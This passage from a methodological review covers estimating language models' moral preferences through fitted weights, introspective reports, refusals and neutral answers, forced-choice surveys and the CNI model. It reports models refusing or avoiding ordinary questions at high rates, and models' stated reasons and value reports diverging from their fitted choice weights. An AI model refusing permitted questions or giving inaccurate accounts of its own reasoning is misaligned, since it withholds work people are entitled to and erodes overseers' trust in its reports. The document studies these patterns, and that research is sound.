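Freedman and Toni found a similar gap. Their fitted weights predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the weights only 61 percent of the time. A rule that gave every attribute the same weight predicted the choices about 11 percent less accurately. Two answers by the same model to the same problem agreed only 73 percent of the time when the order of the attributes or options could differ, so a rule based on the attributes could hardly have predicted much better than the fitted weights did.

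Freedman and Toni multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the two options' ratings (low, medium or high) to find which attribute drove a particular choice. For example, efficacy might have a weight of 1.2 and safety a weight of 0.8. If drug A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 in favor of A and safety contributes 1.6 against it. The model should then choose A about 40 percent of the time, and safety is the main reason for choosing B, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

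Many of the mismatches between the attribute picked out by the weights and the one the model named occurred when the two largest contributions were similar. In the quarter of cases where these contributions were closest, the model named a different attribute 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent where they were furthest apart. Freedman and Toni also examined 314 cases in which the two attributes differed. Removing the information about the attribute picked out by the weights changed the choice in 59.2 percent of them, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0 percent. This is good evidence that the weights capture something that matters to the choice and that the model's explanation partly misses.

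However, Freedman and Toni did not ask the models what they believed, so the weights they estimated reflect both beliefs and values. They told the models to choose the drug with the best five-year outcome for patients, so a large weight on adherence, for instance, could just reflect a belief that drugs don't work if patients stop taking them.

Fitted weights seem to be a stable feature of how a model behaves in a given task. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights for models that judge the quality of answers, using each judge's verdicts on separate attributes to predict its overall verdict. Weights from two halves of the same judge's data agreed closely (reliability 0.91 to 0.99), while the weights of different judges had an average correlation of 0.61. According to the paper, such weights describe behavior and not the computation inside the model.

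Models can also learn to report their weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character's weights never appeared in the training data, and they were random, so the models could not guess them from common sense. Weights fitted to the models' later choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, which suggests that the logit method can recover the weights that guide choices. The weights the models reported in separate conversations correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Training on examples of accurate reports raised both correlations to about 0.75.

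*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) followed the same process during training in a model with 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the model's choices already matched the intended value weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, even though the researchers had never trained it to report anything. A model can therefore have stable value weights that it cannot yet describe, so inaccurate reports don't show that it has none. Smaller models in the same family learned to make the choices but never learned to report their weights accurately.

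### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

The logit model puts everything that isn't a preference into a single noise term. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) replaces that term with several specific kinds of imperfection and estimates them together with the preferences.

They had three open-weight models of 27 to 31 billion parameters play games against a scripted partner. In one, the players choose how much to contribute to a shared good. In another, they risk a loss if they contribute too little between them, and in the third they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. The formula for preferences is

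U = [θ_m((1 − θ_a)X + θ_a·Y) − θ_eq·|X − Y| + θ_env·E] / 10

where *X* is the model's own money, *Y* the partner's money and *E* the effect on the environment. θ_m is the weight on money, θ_a the share of that weight that goes to the partner, θ_eq the weight against inequality and θ_env the weight on the environment. The sizes of θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env must add up to 1, which serves the same purpose as fixing τ in the medical study.

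A model with these preferences may still play badly. It can discount later rounds, sometimes ignore them, repeat its last move out of habit, choose imprecisely or pick at random. A small contribution could come from indifference to the partner or from failing to think ahead, and the method estimates how plausible each combination of explanations is. Abels and colleagues told the models exactly how the partner would behave, to reduce the chance of mistaking a wrong belief about the partner for selfishness. This assumes that the models believed what they were told.

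The researchers gave the models instructions describing 23 sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment. The fitted weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the game. In scenarios not used for fitting, the joint model, which estimated both priorities and imperfections, predicted choices better than a model that kept the instructed priorities fixed and estimated only the imperfections. It also did better than one that estimated the priorities but assumed nearly perfect play.

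Without such instructions, standard tests of generosity suggested that the models valued their partner's money about as much as their own. In the games, θ_a was close to zero. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the weights from the tests also underestimated how much money the model would get in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating everything together does not guarantee a unique separation of preferences from mistakes. When several combinations fit about equally well, the result depends partly on normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. Abels and colleagues' assumptions favor explanations with careful planning and few random choices. Their model also leaves out an imperfection that is important for moral dilemmas. It spreads random choices evenly over all the options, whereas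 a trained "no" always replaces the answer with the same one.

### Applying the method to the footbridge

Suppose that a researcher wants to estimate *k* for a model that answers the footbridge dilemma. The steps would be roughly as follows.

1. **Write the versions.** Combine six numbers of people on the track with ten physical descriptions that make the rescue more or less likely, for 60 versions in all.
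2. **Ask for beliefs.** In fresh contexts, ask how likely the people are to survive if the man is pushed (*p*) and if he isn't (*q*). Ask each question five times and average the answers.
3. **Ask for choices.** In other fresh contexts, ask whether to push, 20 times per version, with the order of the options reversed half the time. Any example reply should favor neither answer.
4. **Check the pattern.** Calculate the expected number of lives saved on the track, *G* = (*p* − *q*)*N*, and see whether the push rate rises with it. If the rate is flat, the data can't provide a value for *k*.
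5. **Fit the weights.** Estimate *b* and *k* in the formula below, which assumes that the push is certain to kill the man.
6. **Test the result.** Predict the push rate for versions left out of the fit.

logit(push rate) = b(G − 1 − k)

For example, suppose the model pushes 20 percent of the time when it expects to save two people and 80 percent of the time when it expects to save four. The logits are −1.39 and 1.39, so each extra life adds 1.39, which is *b*. The push rate reaches 50 percent at three lives, so 1 + *k* = 3 and *k* = 2. The model apparently treats using the man as equivalent to two further deaths. The fit predicts a push rate of 94 percent when the model expects to save five people.

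The researcher can then ask the model, in another fresh context, how many people it would have to expect to save before it would push the man. An answer of three would match its choices. The researcher should ask what the model would do, because asking what the number should be invites a recommendation for other people.

Reported beliefs make it possible to estimate *k* separately from *p*, which can't be done from choices alone. But a trained leaning toward "no" can still affect the estimate of *k*. A model with a *k* of 1 and the default described earlier, saying "push" one time in five, would report the same beliefs, push at the same rate in all 60 versions and pass the same test on new versions.

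## Refusals, neutral answers and missing data

The footbridge fit uses only answers that choose between pushing and not pushing, and many replies choose neither. In one version of Himmelreich's test, o3-mini refused 86 times, and dropping those refusals leaves 14 answers from which to estimate its push rate. How much this harms the estimate depends on why the model refused and on what counts as a refusal, because researchers often put quite different replies into a single category such as "invalid".

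### Four kinds of non-answer

| Reply | What it suggests | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: "I can't help with that" | A refusal norm that responds to the topic, the asker or the format | Change the topic and keep the outcomes the same |
| "It depends" | A missing fact that would change the answer, or reluctance to commit | Supply the fact |
| Indifference: "Both are equally bad" | A net case for pushing (S) close to zero, or a rule against ranking the options | Make one option slightly better |
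| Format failure: an essay where the prompt asked for A or B | Trouble with the instruction | Ask a question without moral content in the same format |

An "it depends" answer can show which facts matter to a model's judgment. For example, "it depends on whether the man agreed to be pushed" suggests that his consent matters. A researcher can specify in the story whether he agreed, then ask again in a fresh context. If the model now gives a definite answer, its first reply was probably sincere. If it says that the answer depends on the man's age, and then on something else once his age is given, it is probably avoiding a verdict.

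An answer that two options are equally good or bad is a claim about values, which a researcher can test by changing one option slightly. Suppose a model rates the death of one French person and the death of one Spanish person as equally bad. The researcher then raises the number of Spanish deaths to two. If the original options were equally bad by the model's values, it should now prefer the one French death. If it still rates them as equal, it either treats the options as impossible to compare or follows a rule against ranking people by nationality. Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument and use it to distinguish options that are equally good from options that nobody can rank.

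A format failure is weak evidence about a model's values, although the reply may still contain an answer. One can test whether the format is the problem by asking "Which track has more people on it, A or B?" A model that answers this question with an essay will probably answer the dilemma with one too.

A single reply can also fit several rows of the table. "As an AI, I have no opinions, but most people think pushing him is wrong" combines a disclaimer with a leaning, so the two are worth recording separately.

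### Which answers developers ask for

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists rules from the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view", "No topic is off limits" (with an exception for a separate set of safety rules) and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". OpenAI also wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models should avoid steering users with an agenda. A model that follows these rules would discuss the footbridge case but might well withhold a verdict. A balanced answer may therefore be what the developer wanted, while an outright refusal is more likely to be a mistake.

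Many of these rules are defaults. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) distinguishes root-level rules, which are fixed, from defaults that users or developers can override. If neutrality is such a default, a prompt such as "you must pick one" overrides it. A model that stays neutral until someone tells it to choose is then following its rules both times, so the change in its answer doesn't show that it was hiding anything.

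OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for thought experiments, whose premises are largely unsupported. A model's objection to "his body will stop the trolley" may reflect doubt about the physics or a learned tendency to point out doubtful claims. Asking the model how likely the body is to stop the trolley would help distinguish the two.

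The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It organizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers it similar to the old version in philosophy and in practice. Two of the passages he quotes bear on dilemmas. In one, OpenAI says the model should help users reflect rather than privately decide what they "really" want, which favors laying out considerations over giving a verdict. In the other, OpenAI tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. An agent that follows this rule should not treat a staged emergency as a game, though the rule covers actions and not opinions about stories.

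Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. If training reflects that contrast, Claude's reticence may be harder to separate from its values, because it would come from a general disposition such as fairness rather than a rule about certain topics.

Such documents suggest what to test, but they are poor evidence of what a model does. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's Spec as a guiding goal, and OpenAI built a set of tests to measure how well its models follow it.

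### What happens when researchers force an answer

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of forced answers. It uses the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, but cannot choose a neutral answer. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options.

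Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the statements and the options without requiring a choice. Four models never picked an option, and even the most compliant one did not pick one for about a quarter of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of these invalid replies, ten from each model. In 95 of them the model said that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 replies refused to answer, while 63 argued for both sides and 22 argued for one side. An automatic count would have counted the replies that argued for one or both sides as refusals.

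Even people find these replies hard to classify. The two researchers who labeled them disagreed on 18, and in 10 of those only one saw a refusal.

More forceful prompts had very different effects on different models. One version of Mistral 7B always chose an option when told to. The GPT-4 models almost never did, even when the prompt said that the user would otherwise lose their job. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt added threats of this kind. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to small changes in wording, giving contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements across ten paraphrases of the question.

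Researchers still force models to answer. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced test as a consistent basis for large-scale comparisons of models, though it concedes that the test measures positions on the test itself, not unconstrained political reasoning. But the same prompt can put much more pressure on one model than on another, so a fixed format doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

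In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to save the life of a person from one country or a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries and in both orders. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, the model chose "no preference" every time. On a four-point scale without that option, it favored some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found earlier that year with forced choices between two options.

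A habit of favoring the first option can't explain the ranking, because each country appeared in both positions equally often and the effect would cancel out. Small gaps between countries mean little, though, because they could be due to chance. Each country's score was the average of 60 ratings, so if the model had picked at random between "somewhat prefer A" and "somewhat prefer B", the scores would still have had a standard error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

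Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to the question format. They may be right about the ranking, but the neutral answers also need an explanation. The model chose "no preference" in every comparison, even at a temperature of 1. It seems more likely that the model was applying a firm principle that all lives count equally, or a rule against ranking nationalities, than that it weighed each pair separately and found them equal every time. Khan and colleagues only compared one life with one life. Comparing one life with two would show whether the neutral answers reflect equal concern or a refusal to compare.

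### Modeling avoidance before leaning

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, keep the non-answers and analyze them first. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues in the United States and put them to two standard models, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 1B, and to four versions of these that they had trained to sound liberal or conservative. The models replied in free text, and another language model sorted each reply into strongly agree, agree, disagree, strongly disagree or "prefer not to answer".

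In the first stage, a logistic formula predicts whether the model avoids statement *i*:

Pr(avoid *i*) = exp(α_i(η − β_i)) / (1 + exp(α_i(η − β_i)))

Here η is the model's general tendency to avoid statements and β_i is the level of that tendency at which it avoids statement *i* half the time. α_i measures how sharply the statement separates avoidant models from others. If α_i is 1 and η is 2.5 higher than β_i, the model avoids the statement 92 percent of the time. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would produce negative probabilities and probabilities above 1.)

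The second stage uses only the replies that took a position. It applies a similar formula to each step on the scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree to estimate how far the model leans left or right. The steps can differ in size, so moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" can take a stronger leaning on one statement than on another.

| Version | Avoidance, GPT-3.5 | Avoidance, Llama 3.2 1B |
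|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 55.0% |
| Trained to be liberal | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained to be conservative | 1.7% | 12.6% |

The standard models avoided most statements, and when they did answer, their scores fell between those of the liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues infer that ordinary models are much less ideological than earlier studies claimed. The results clearly show that these two models rarely expressed a position, but they are weaker evidence about what the models would favor if they did. GPT-3.5 took a position on about 8 of the 105 statements in a typical run, and a model that avoids a topic can still have a leaning that affects, for example, which facts it mentions.

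Wachter and colleagues cite research on human surveys to argue that a middle option such as "maybe" is ambiguous and is no substitute for an explicit option to decline. Their scale has no middle category, so a reply that weighs both sides and finds them equal has to be classified as agreement, disagreement or "prefer not to answer". The avoidance rate may therefore include many balanced answers of the kind that Röttger and colleagues found.

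One underlying trait can't explain both stages, so each model needs one number for avoidance and another for leaning. Wachter and colleagues use a single symbol, θ, for the trait in both formulas and describe it as a score for ideological bias, but they fit "another θ" for the second stage. In their data, the liberal GPT-3.5 avoids 0.4 percent of statements, the standard version in the middle avoids 92.6 percent and the conservative version avoids 1.7 percent. If the trait ran from left to right, a logistic curve couldn't fit this pattern, because it can only rise or only fall along the scale. If the trait were the strength of the bias, whatever its direction, it could explain the avoidance but couldn't distinguish the liberal version from the conservative one.

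The two numbers may still be related, for instance if reticent models tend to have milder views. We can't tell from these data, because the researchers created the link by training four of the models to take sides. The sample is also smaller than the number of replies suggests. The researchers collected 105 replies per model to reach 630 for each statement, enough to meet a common rule for this method, but those replies came from only six models.

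### Neutral options in values and in dilemmas

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the effects of offering 24 models a neutral option in questions about abstract values, in particular cases, or in both. To measure stated preferences, they asked which of two values from a list of 16 matters more, such as truthfulness or privacy. To measure revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action supports different values. The usual forced choice required models to pick a side, while an expanded choice also accepted "equal preference" or "depends". The researchers ranked the values by how often each one won, leaving out neutral answers, and calculated the correlation between the stated and revealed rankings.

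When the stated question allowed neutral answers, 48 to 100 percent of answers were neutral, depending on the model. A question like "Is truthfulness more important than privacy?" leaves out nearly all the details a sensible person would want, so "depends" is a good answer and doesn't show that a model lacks priorities. A neutral answer is more informative in a dilemma, which supplies those details. The Llama models still chose a side in most dilemmas, while versions of Mistral 3 8B were neutral in nearly all of them.

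| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

Allowing neutral answers to the abstract question removed the comparisons on which the model had no firm view, and its answers to the rest matched its choices in dilemmas much better. With neutral answers allowed, the match also tended to be closer for more capable models (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). When models had to pick an option in both the abstract question and the dilemma, the match had no clear relation to capability.

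The collapse in the last row could come from missing data, so it doesn't show that the models' values contradict their choices. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on 48 percent of them, 62 are left, which is a reasonable basis for a ranking. If it is neutral on 95 percent, only 6 are left, and ranking 16 values takes at least 15 comparisons. When the dilemmas also produce mostly neutral answers, both rankings are based on very little data. Mahajan and colleagues accept that discarding neutral answers affects their results, and recommend that future work model those answers explicitly.

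### Does forcing reveal a preference or create one?

If a model answers "equal" and then picks a side under pressure, the neutral answer may have hidden a preference. It is also possible that the model had no preference and picked a side because the prompt required one.

The results of Mahajan and colleagues support both readings, one for dilemmas and the other for abstract questions. The forced choices in dilemmas seem to reflect something real, since they agreed with the priorities that the models gave when neutral answers were allowed. Many of the forced answers to abstract questions look more like noise, since agreement improved when the researchers removed the pairs on which a model answered neutrally when allowed to. But even the unforced rankings may not guide the choices. When the researchers put a model's own stated ranking into its instructions, its choices often matched that ranking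 less well than before, and this happened consistently with the Claude models.

Repeating a forced question can help show whether a neutral answer hides a preference. If a model calls two options equal but picks the same one in 95 of 100 forced trials, with the order reversed half the time, something about that option is making the model choose it. A split of 52 to 48 gives no sign of a preference. Mahajan and colleagues used deterministic settings, so a 51 percent leaning would look the same as a 99 percent one.

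A consistent choice can come from a small preference. Suppose that a model values a life in country A at 1.2 times a life in country B, and that its choices are very sensitive to differences in value, with *b* = 10 in the logit rule. When forced to save one person from either A or B, it picks A in 88 percent of trials, but when the alternative is two people from B, it picks A less than 0.1 percent of the time. A ranking of countries based on the first choice would make the model look strongly biased, although one additional life outweighs the bias. The number of lives needed to reverse a forced choice therefore measures a hidden preference better than how often the model makes that choice.

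The neutral answer in my example is also nearly accurate, because a person who thought two options differed by a fifth of a life might well call them equal.

### Scoring only the answers

Dropping non-answers creates a different error from forcing a choice. Suppose that a model would say "push" in 50 of 100 conversations and "don't push" in the other 50 if it never declined to answer. But its training discourages endorsing a killing, so it declines in 80 percent of the "push" conversations and 20 percent of the "don't push" conversations. A researcher who drops the refusals is left with 10 "push" answers and 40 "don't push" answers, and reports a push rate of 20 percent instead of 50 percent.

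This is selection bias: the answers that remain are not a fair sample of the answers the model would have given. If *s* is the share of conversations in which the model would say "push", *g* the chance that it voices such an answer and *h* the chance that it voices a "don't push", then

logit(observed push rate) = logit(*s*) + ln(*g*/*h*)

In the example, ln(0.2/0.8) is −1.39, so with *b* = 1 the researcher will overestimate the weight *k* by 1.39 lives. The trained leaning toward "no" described earlier would cause the same error.

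Refusals can also distort an average when they depend only on the question. Suppose a survey has equal numbers of mild and grave dilemmas. The model favors acting in 80 percent of the mild ones and 20 percent of the grave ones, so its true average is 50 percent. If it answers 90 percent of the mild dilemmas but only 10 percent of the grave ones, the average among its answers is 74 percent. The researcher can correct this error by calculating a rate for each group and weighting the groups equally. Statisticians call such data missing at random, which means the gaps depend only on things the researcher has recorded. Reweighting cannot fix the first example, because the gaps there depend on the missing answers themselves.

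Researchers can report a range even when they don't know why a model refused. In Himmelreich's test with "yes" listed first, o3-mini gave 2 yes answers, 12 no answers and 86 refusals. The push rate among its answers is 14 percent, but the rate across all responses could be anywhere from 2 percent, if every refusal counts as a no, to 88 percent, if every refusal counts as a yes. With "no" listed first, it gave 2 yes answers, 46 no answers and 52 refusals. The rate among its answers falls to 4 percent, although it said yes just as often, and the range is 2 to 54 percent. These ranges are too wide to show much about the model's values.

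The range assumes that each refusal hides an answer, which is usually reasonable for a person who leaves a question blank. But a model that declines may never have computed a verdict. The missing answer is then what the model would say under some other prompt, and different prompts may produce different answers.

### Varying the topic and the asker

Researchers can separate a refusal norm from a close decision by changing the topic or the asker while keeping the trade-off the same. For example, a dam operator can divert a flood away from several people, but doing so will drown one person elsewhere. In one version the dam is in an ordinary valley, and in the other it is on a disputed border during a war. The act, the number of deaths and the stated probabilities are identical, and neither version gives anyone's nationality. The researcher also varies the number of people at risk in both versions.

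If a model is neutral because the options are nearly balanced, its neutral answers should disappear as the case becomes one-sided. A simple way to express this is to let the model take a side only when the net case for acting, S, is clearly above or below zero:

Pr(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S − t)))

Pr(don't act) = 1 / (1 + exp(S + t))

The remaining probability goes to a neutral answer, and *t* sets how strong the case must be before the model chooses an option. For example, suppose a model with *t* = 2 assigns the diversion a 100 percent chance of working and gives the act an extra weight of two lives, so that S = *N* − 3. It gives a neutral answer 76 percent of the time with three people at risk, and less than 1 percent of the time with ten. A rule about sensitive topics and trouble with the format would each produce a different pattern. The table shows invented rates of non-answers for each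 explanation.

| Version | Close decision | Rule about the topic | Trouble with the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley, 3 at risk | 76% | 5% | 20% |
| Valley, 10 at risk | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Border, 3 at risk | 76% | 70% | 20% |
| Border, 10 at risk | 1% | 70% | 20% |

Real data will probably mix these patterns, but a formula with a separate term for each can estimate how much each contributes. It also uses the neutral answers instead of discarding them.

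The war may change what the model believes as well as how sensitive the topic is. For example, the model may treat it as more likely that the people downstream have already fled. The researcher should therefore ask the model in fresh contexts how likely each group is to survive, and adjust the story if the estimates differ between versions.

The asker can vary in the same way. One prompt could begin with "I teach an ethics seminar", another with "I operate this dam", and a third could leave the asker unidentified. If the model answers the teacher but not the operator, the outcomes in the story can't explain the difference. The model may be following a rule about who should receive such advice, or it may be responding to the risk of a real flood. Adding that the operator retired years ago and is describing a past event would remove most of the danger but keep the profession, so a continued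 refusal would be evidence of the rule.

In the closest existing experiment, Khan and colleagues changed the model's role rather than the asker's. Models judged the same job applicants' cover letters as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant, and the role significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions studied. But the role descriptions weren't entirely neutral. The hiring manager worked for an organization "focused on improvement and progress", which could be a reason to prefer some letters. A sentence that introduces the asker should avoid any hint about which answer would be welcome.

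Researchers should also assign the forced and expanded formats at random within each version. If the border story produces more refusals in the expanded format and more "don't act" answers in the forced one, some of those "don't act" answers would probably have been refusals if the forced format had allowed them.

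## Separating consequences, rules and a tendency to say no

Someone who follows a rule against killing will not push the man off the footbridge, and neither will someone who dislikes intervening in anything. A single dilemma can't tell them apart, because the rule and the reluctance both favor doing nothing. In the footbridge formula, a general reluctance to act, *i*, simply adds to *k*, the weight against using a person as a means:

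S = pN − 1 − k − i

To separate them, a researcher can add a case in which the rule calls for action. Suppose that a stranger is about to push the man and the respondent can stop him. Intervening saves the man and prevents his use as a means, but it costs the lives on the track:

S′ = 1 + k − pN − i

Adding the two equations leaves only −2*i*. For example, a respondent with *b* = 1 who pushes 20 percent of the time (S = −1.39) and stops the stranger 50 percent of the time (S′ = 0) has an *i* of about 0.7. With five people on the track and a push that is certain to work, *k* is about 4.7, whereas using the push rate alone would give 5.4.

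The calculation assumes that the respondent objects to the stranger's push as strongly as to its own. Psychologists have argued for years about a similar assumption in the CNI model, the best-known method for separating adherence to rules from a preference for inaction.

### The CNI model

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model, which estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each dilemma has four versions. A norm forbids the act in two of them and requires it in the other two. In each pair, the benefits of acting are greater than the harms in one version and smaller in the other.

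In one dilemma, a hospital director is responsible for a student with a contagious virus. In the versions where the norm forbids the act, the director could stop the virus from spreading by giving the student a drug that would kill her. In the versions where the norm requires the act, the student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which could spread the virus. The virus either kills children and old people or only causes stomach cramps, and this determines whether the benefits of the act exceed the harms.

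The model represents each answer as a path through a tree:

1. With probability C, the respondent picks the option with the better consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability N, the respondent does what the norm says.
3. If neither happens, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives the chance of inaction in each version. The table shows the results for a respondent who gives some weight to norms (C = 0.2, N = 0.4, I = 0.5) and for one who ignores norms but leans toward inaction (C = 0.2, N = 0, I = 0.7).

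| Version | Chance of inaction | Norm-sensitive | Inaction-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act, benefits greater | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Forbidden act, benefits smaller | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Required act, benefits greater | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Required act, benefits smaller | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.44 | 0.76 |

The two respondents behave the same way whenever the norm forbids the act, as in the standard trolley cases, so only cases where the norm requires the act can distinguish them.

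A researcher can also calculate C, N and I from the rates. For the norm-sensitive respondent, inaction rises by 0.20 when the benefits become smaller than the costs, so C is 0.2. Inaction falls by 0.32 when the norm requires the act, and since this equals (1 − C)N, N is 0.4. The remaining 0.24 equals 0.48 × I, so I is 0.5. Because there are four rates and only three unknowns, the rates also provide one check on the model. The change in consequences must alter inaction by the same amount under both kinds of norm.

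The CNI model has changed how psychologists interpret some findings. People with strong psychopathic traits are more willing than others to sacrifice one person for several, which can look like concern for the greater good. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) lists estimates from a study that compared high and low scorers on these traits. The high scorers had lower estimates for sensitivity to both consequences (C of 0.13 against 0.27) and rules (N of zero against 0.36). These estimates imply that they would still choose a forbidden but beneficial act more often, 54 percent of the time compared with 46 percent for the low scorers.

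The wording of the question matters too. When the researchers asked people what they would do rather than what was acceptable, the I parameter rose from 0.48 to 0.61 in one study and from 0.44 to 0.58 in another.

### Whether respondents see the intended norms

In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) reject the idea that a preference for inaction is separate from following rules. "First, do no harm" is a moral rule, and anyone who applies it consistently will seem biased against action. They also argue that the norm against killing is much stronger than the norm requiring people to stop others from killing.

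The estimates can be wrong when a respondent follows the two kinds of norm at different rates. Suppose that C is 0.2 and I is 0.5, so the respondent has no general preference for inaction, but follows a norm with probability 0.6 when it forbids an act and 0.2 when it requires one. The chances of inaction are then 0.64, 0.84, 0.32 and 0.52, in the order of the table. The CNI model fits all four perfectly with an N of 0.4 and an I of 0.67, which wrongly indicates a general preference for inaction.

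Baron and Goodwin's other main objection is that respondents may not accept the norms or consequences the researchers intended, much as they doubt stipulated facts. In one of the 2017 studies, about 30 percent of answers went against both the norm and the consequences when the two agreed. The CNI model needs such answers to estimate I. To find out why people give them, Baron and Goodwin asked 100 people what the person in each story should do, which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favored either.

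The researchers included the virus dilemma and another from the original set, about paying a ransom for a journalist. They classified 26 to 40 percent of answers to these dilemmas as going against both the norm and the consequences, but only 4 to 9 percent did so by the respondents' own classification. One respondent wanted to fly in specialists to treat the student, which would remove the dilemma.

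This is good evidence that many people were answering a different question from the one intended. The figures of 4 to 9 percent may be too low, though, because people gave their views on norms and outcomes after choosing, and Baron and Goodwin suspect that some adjusted those views to fit the choice. Faster respondents also disagreed with the researchers more often, so carelessness probably played a part.

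In their reply, Gawronski and colleagues accept that inaction can express a moral rule, and that the parameter I could reflect either an aversion to causing harm or a habit unrelated to morality. But they hold that N describes behavior, specifically whether people's answers change when the norm changes, whatever they consciously think about norms. The model's predictions differed significantly from the data in only 2 of 23 published studies, and N was above zero in all 23, except in a group selected for high psychopathy scores.

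They also conceded that the ransom dilemma was unsuitable. Changing its norm made no significant difference to answers in six of eight studies and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. Dropping the dilemma did not change the result in 23 of 24 comparisons between groups. This is reassuring about the comparisons, but a good fit and a positive N do not resolve the objection about unequal norms, since the invented respondent above produces both.

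Baron and Goodwin (2021), in a response also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, point out that clearer dilemmas create a different difficulty. In their example, a health provider can give everyone a screening test that saves 1,000 lives, or give a randomly chosen half of its members a better test that saves 1,100. If half of the respondents always choose equal treatment, half always choose more lives and nobody goes against both, then C is 0.5 and N is 1. No answer reaches the last branch of the tree, so the data contain no information about I. Baron and Goodwin would measure a leaning toward inaction with cases where the consequences are identical and no norm favors either option, such as a vaccine exactly as dangerous as the disease.

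Later experiments tested the assumption of equal norms directly. In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer gave 486 people the option to skip a dilemma when they were uncertain. The extra answers let the researchers estimate C and N separately for different versions, and neither stayed constant. In *Norm conflicts and morality* (2026), they also found that people felt more conflicted in some versions than in others, and they recommend letting respondents opt out. The four-way design remains useful, but an exact value of I from the original model is not very reliable.

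### Reluctance to act and reluctance to cause harm

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer a harmful omission to a less harmful act. Baron and Goodwin describe a 1990 study in which many people opposed vaccinating children even though the vaccine would kill only half as many as the disease. Opposition fell greatly when the children the vaccine would kill were also the ones susceptible to dying of the disease. Both cases involved the same act and the same number of deaths, so a general preference for inaction can't explain the difference. People seem to object mainly to causing a death that would not have happened otherwise.

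Another experiment concerned a missile heading for an airliner. A commander could save the airliner by moving a small plane into the missile's path, or by telling the airliner to turn, in which case the missile would hit a small plane behind it. On average, people strongly preferred doing nothing to moving the small plane, but only slightly preferred doing nothing to turning the airliner.

A researcher could adapt the vaccine study to the footbridge by stating that the bridge is about to collapse and kill the man anyway. If a model pushes him only in this version, its earlier refusal probably didn't come from a reluctance to act.

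### CNI estimates for language models

*What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?* (Wu and Deng, 2025) fitted the CNI model to the answers of three open-weight language models, two of them from 2024. Each model was asked about 12 stories in four versions each, ten times per version. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model accepted the act when the prompt did not say that others would see its decision.

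| Model | Forbidden, benefits greater | Forbidden, benefits smaller | Required, benefits greater | Required, benefits smaller | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0 | 0 | 42 | 58 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 9 | 8 | 75 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
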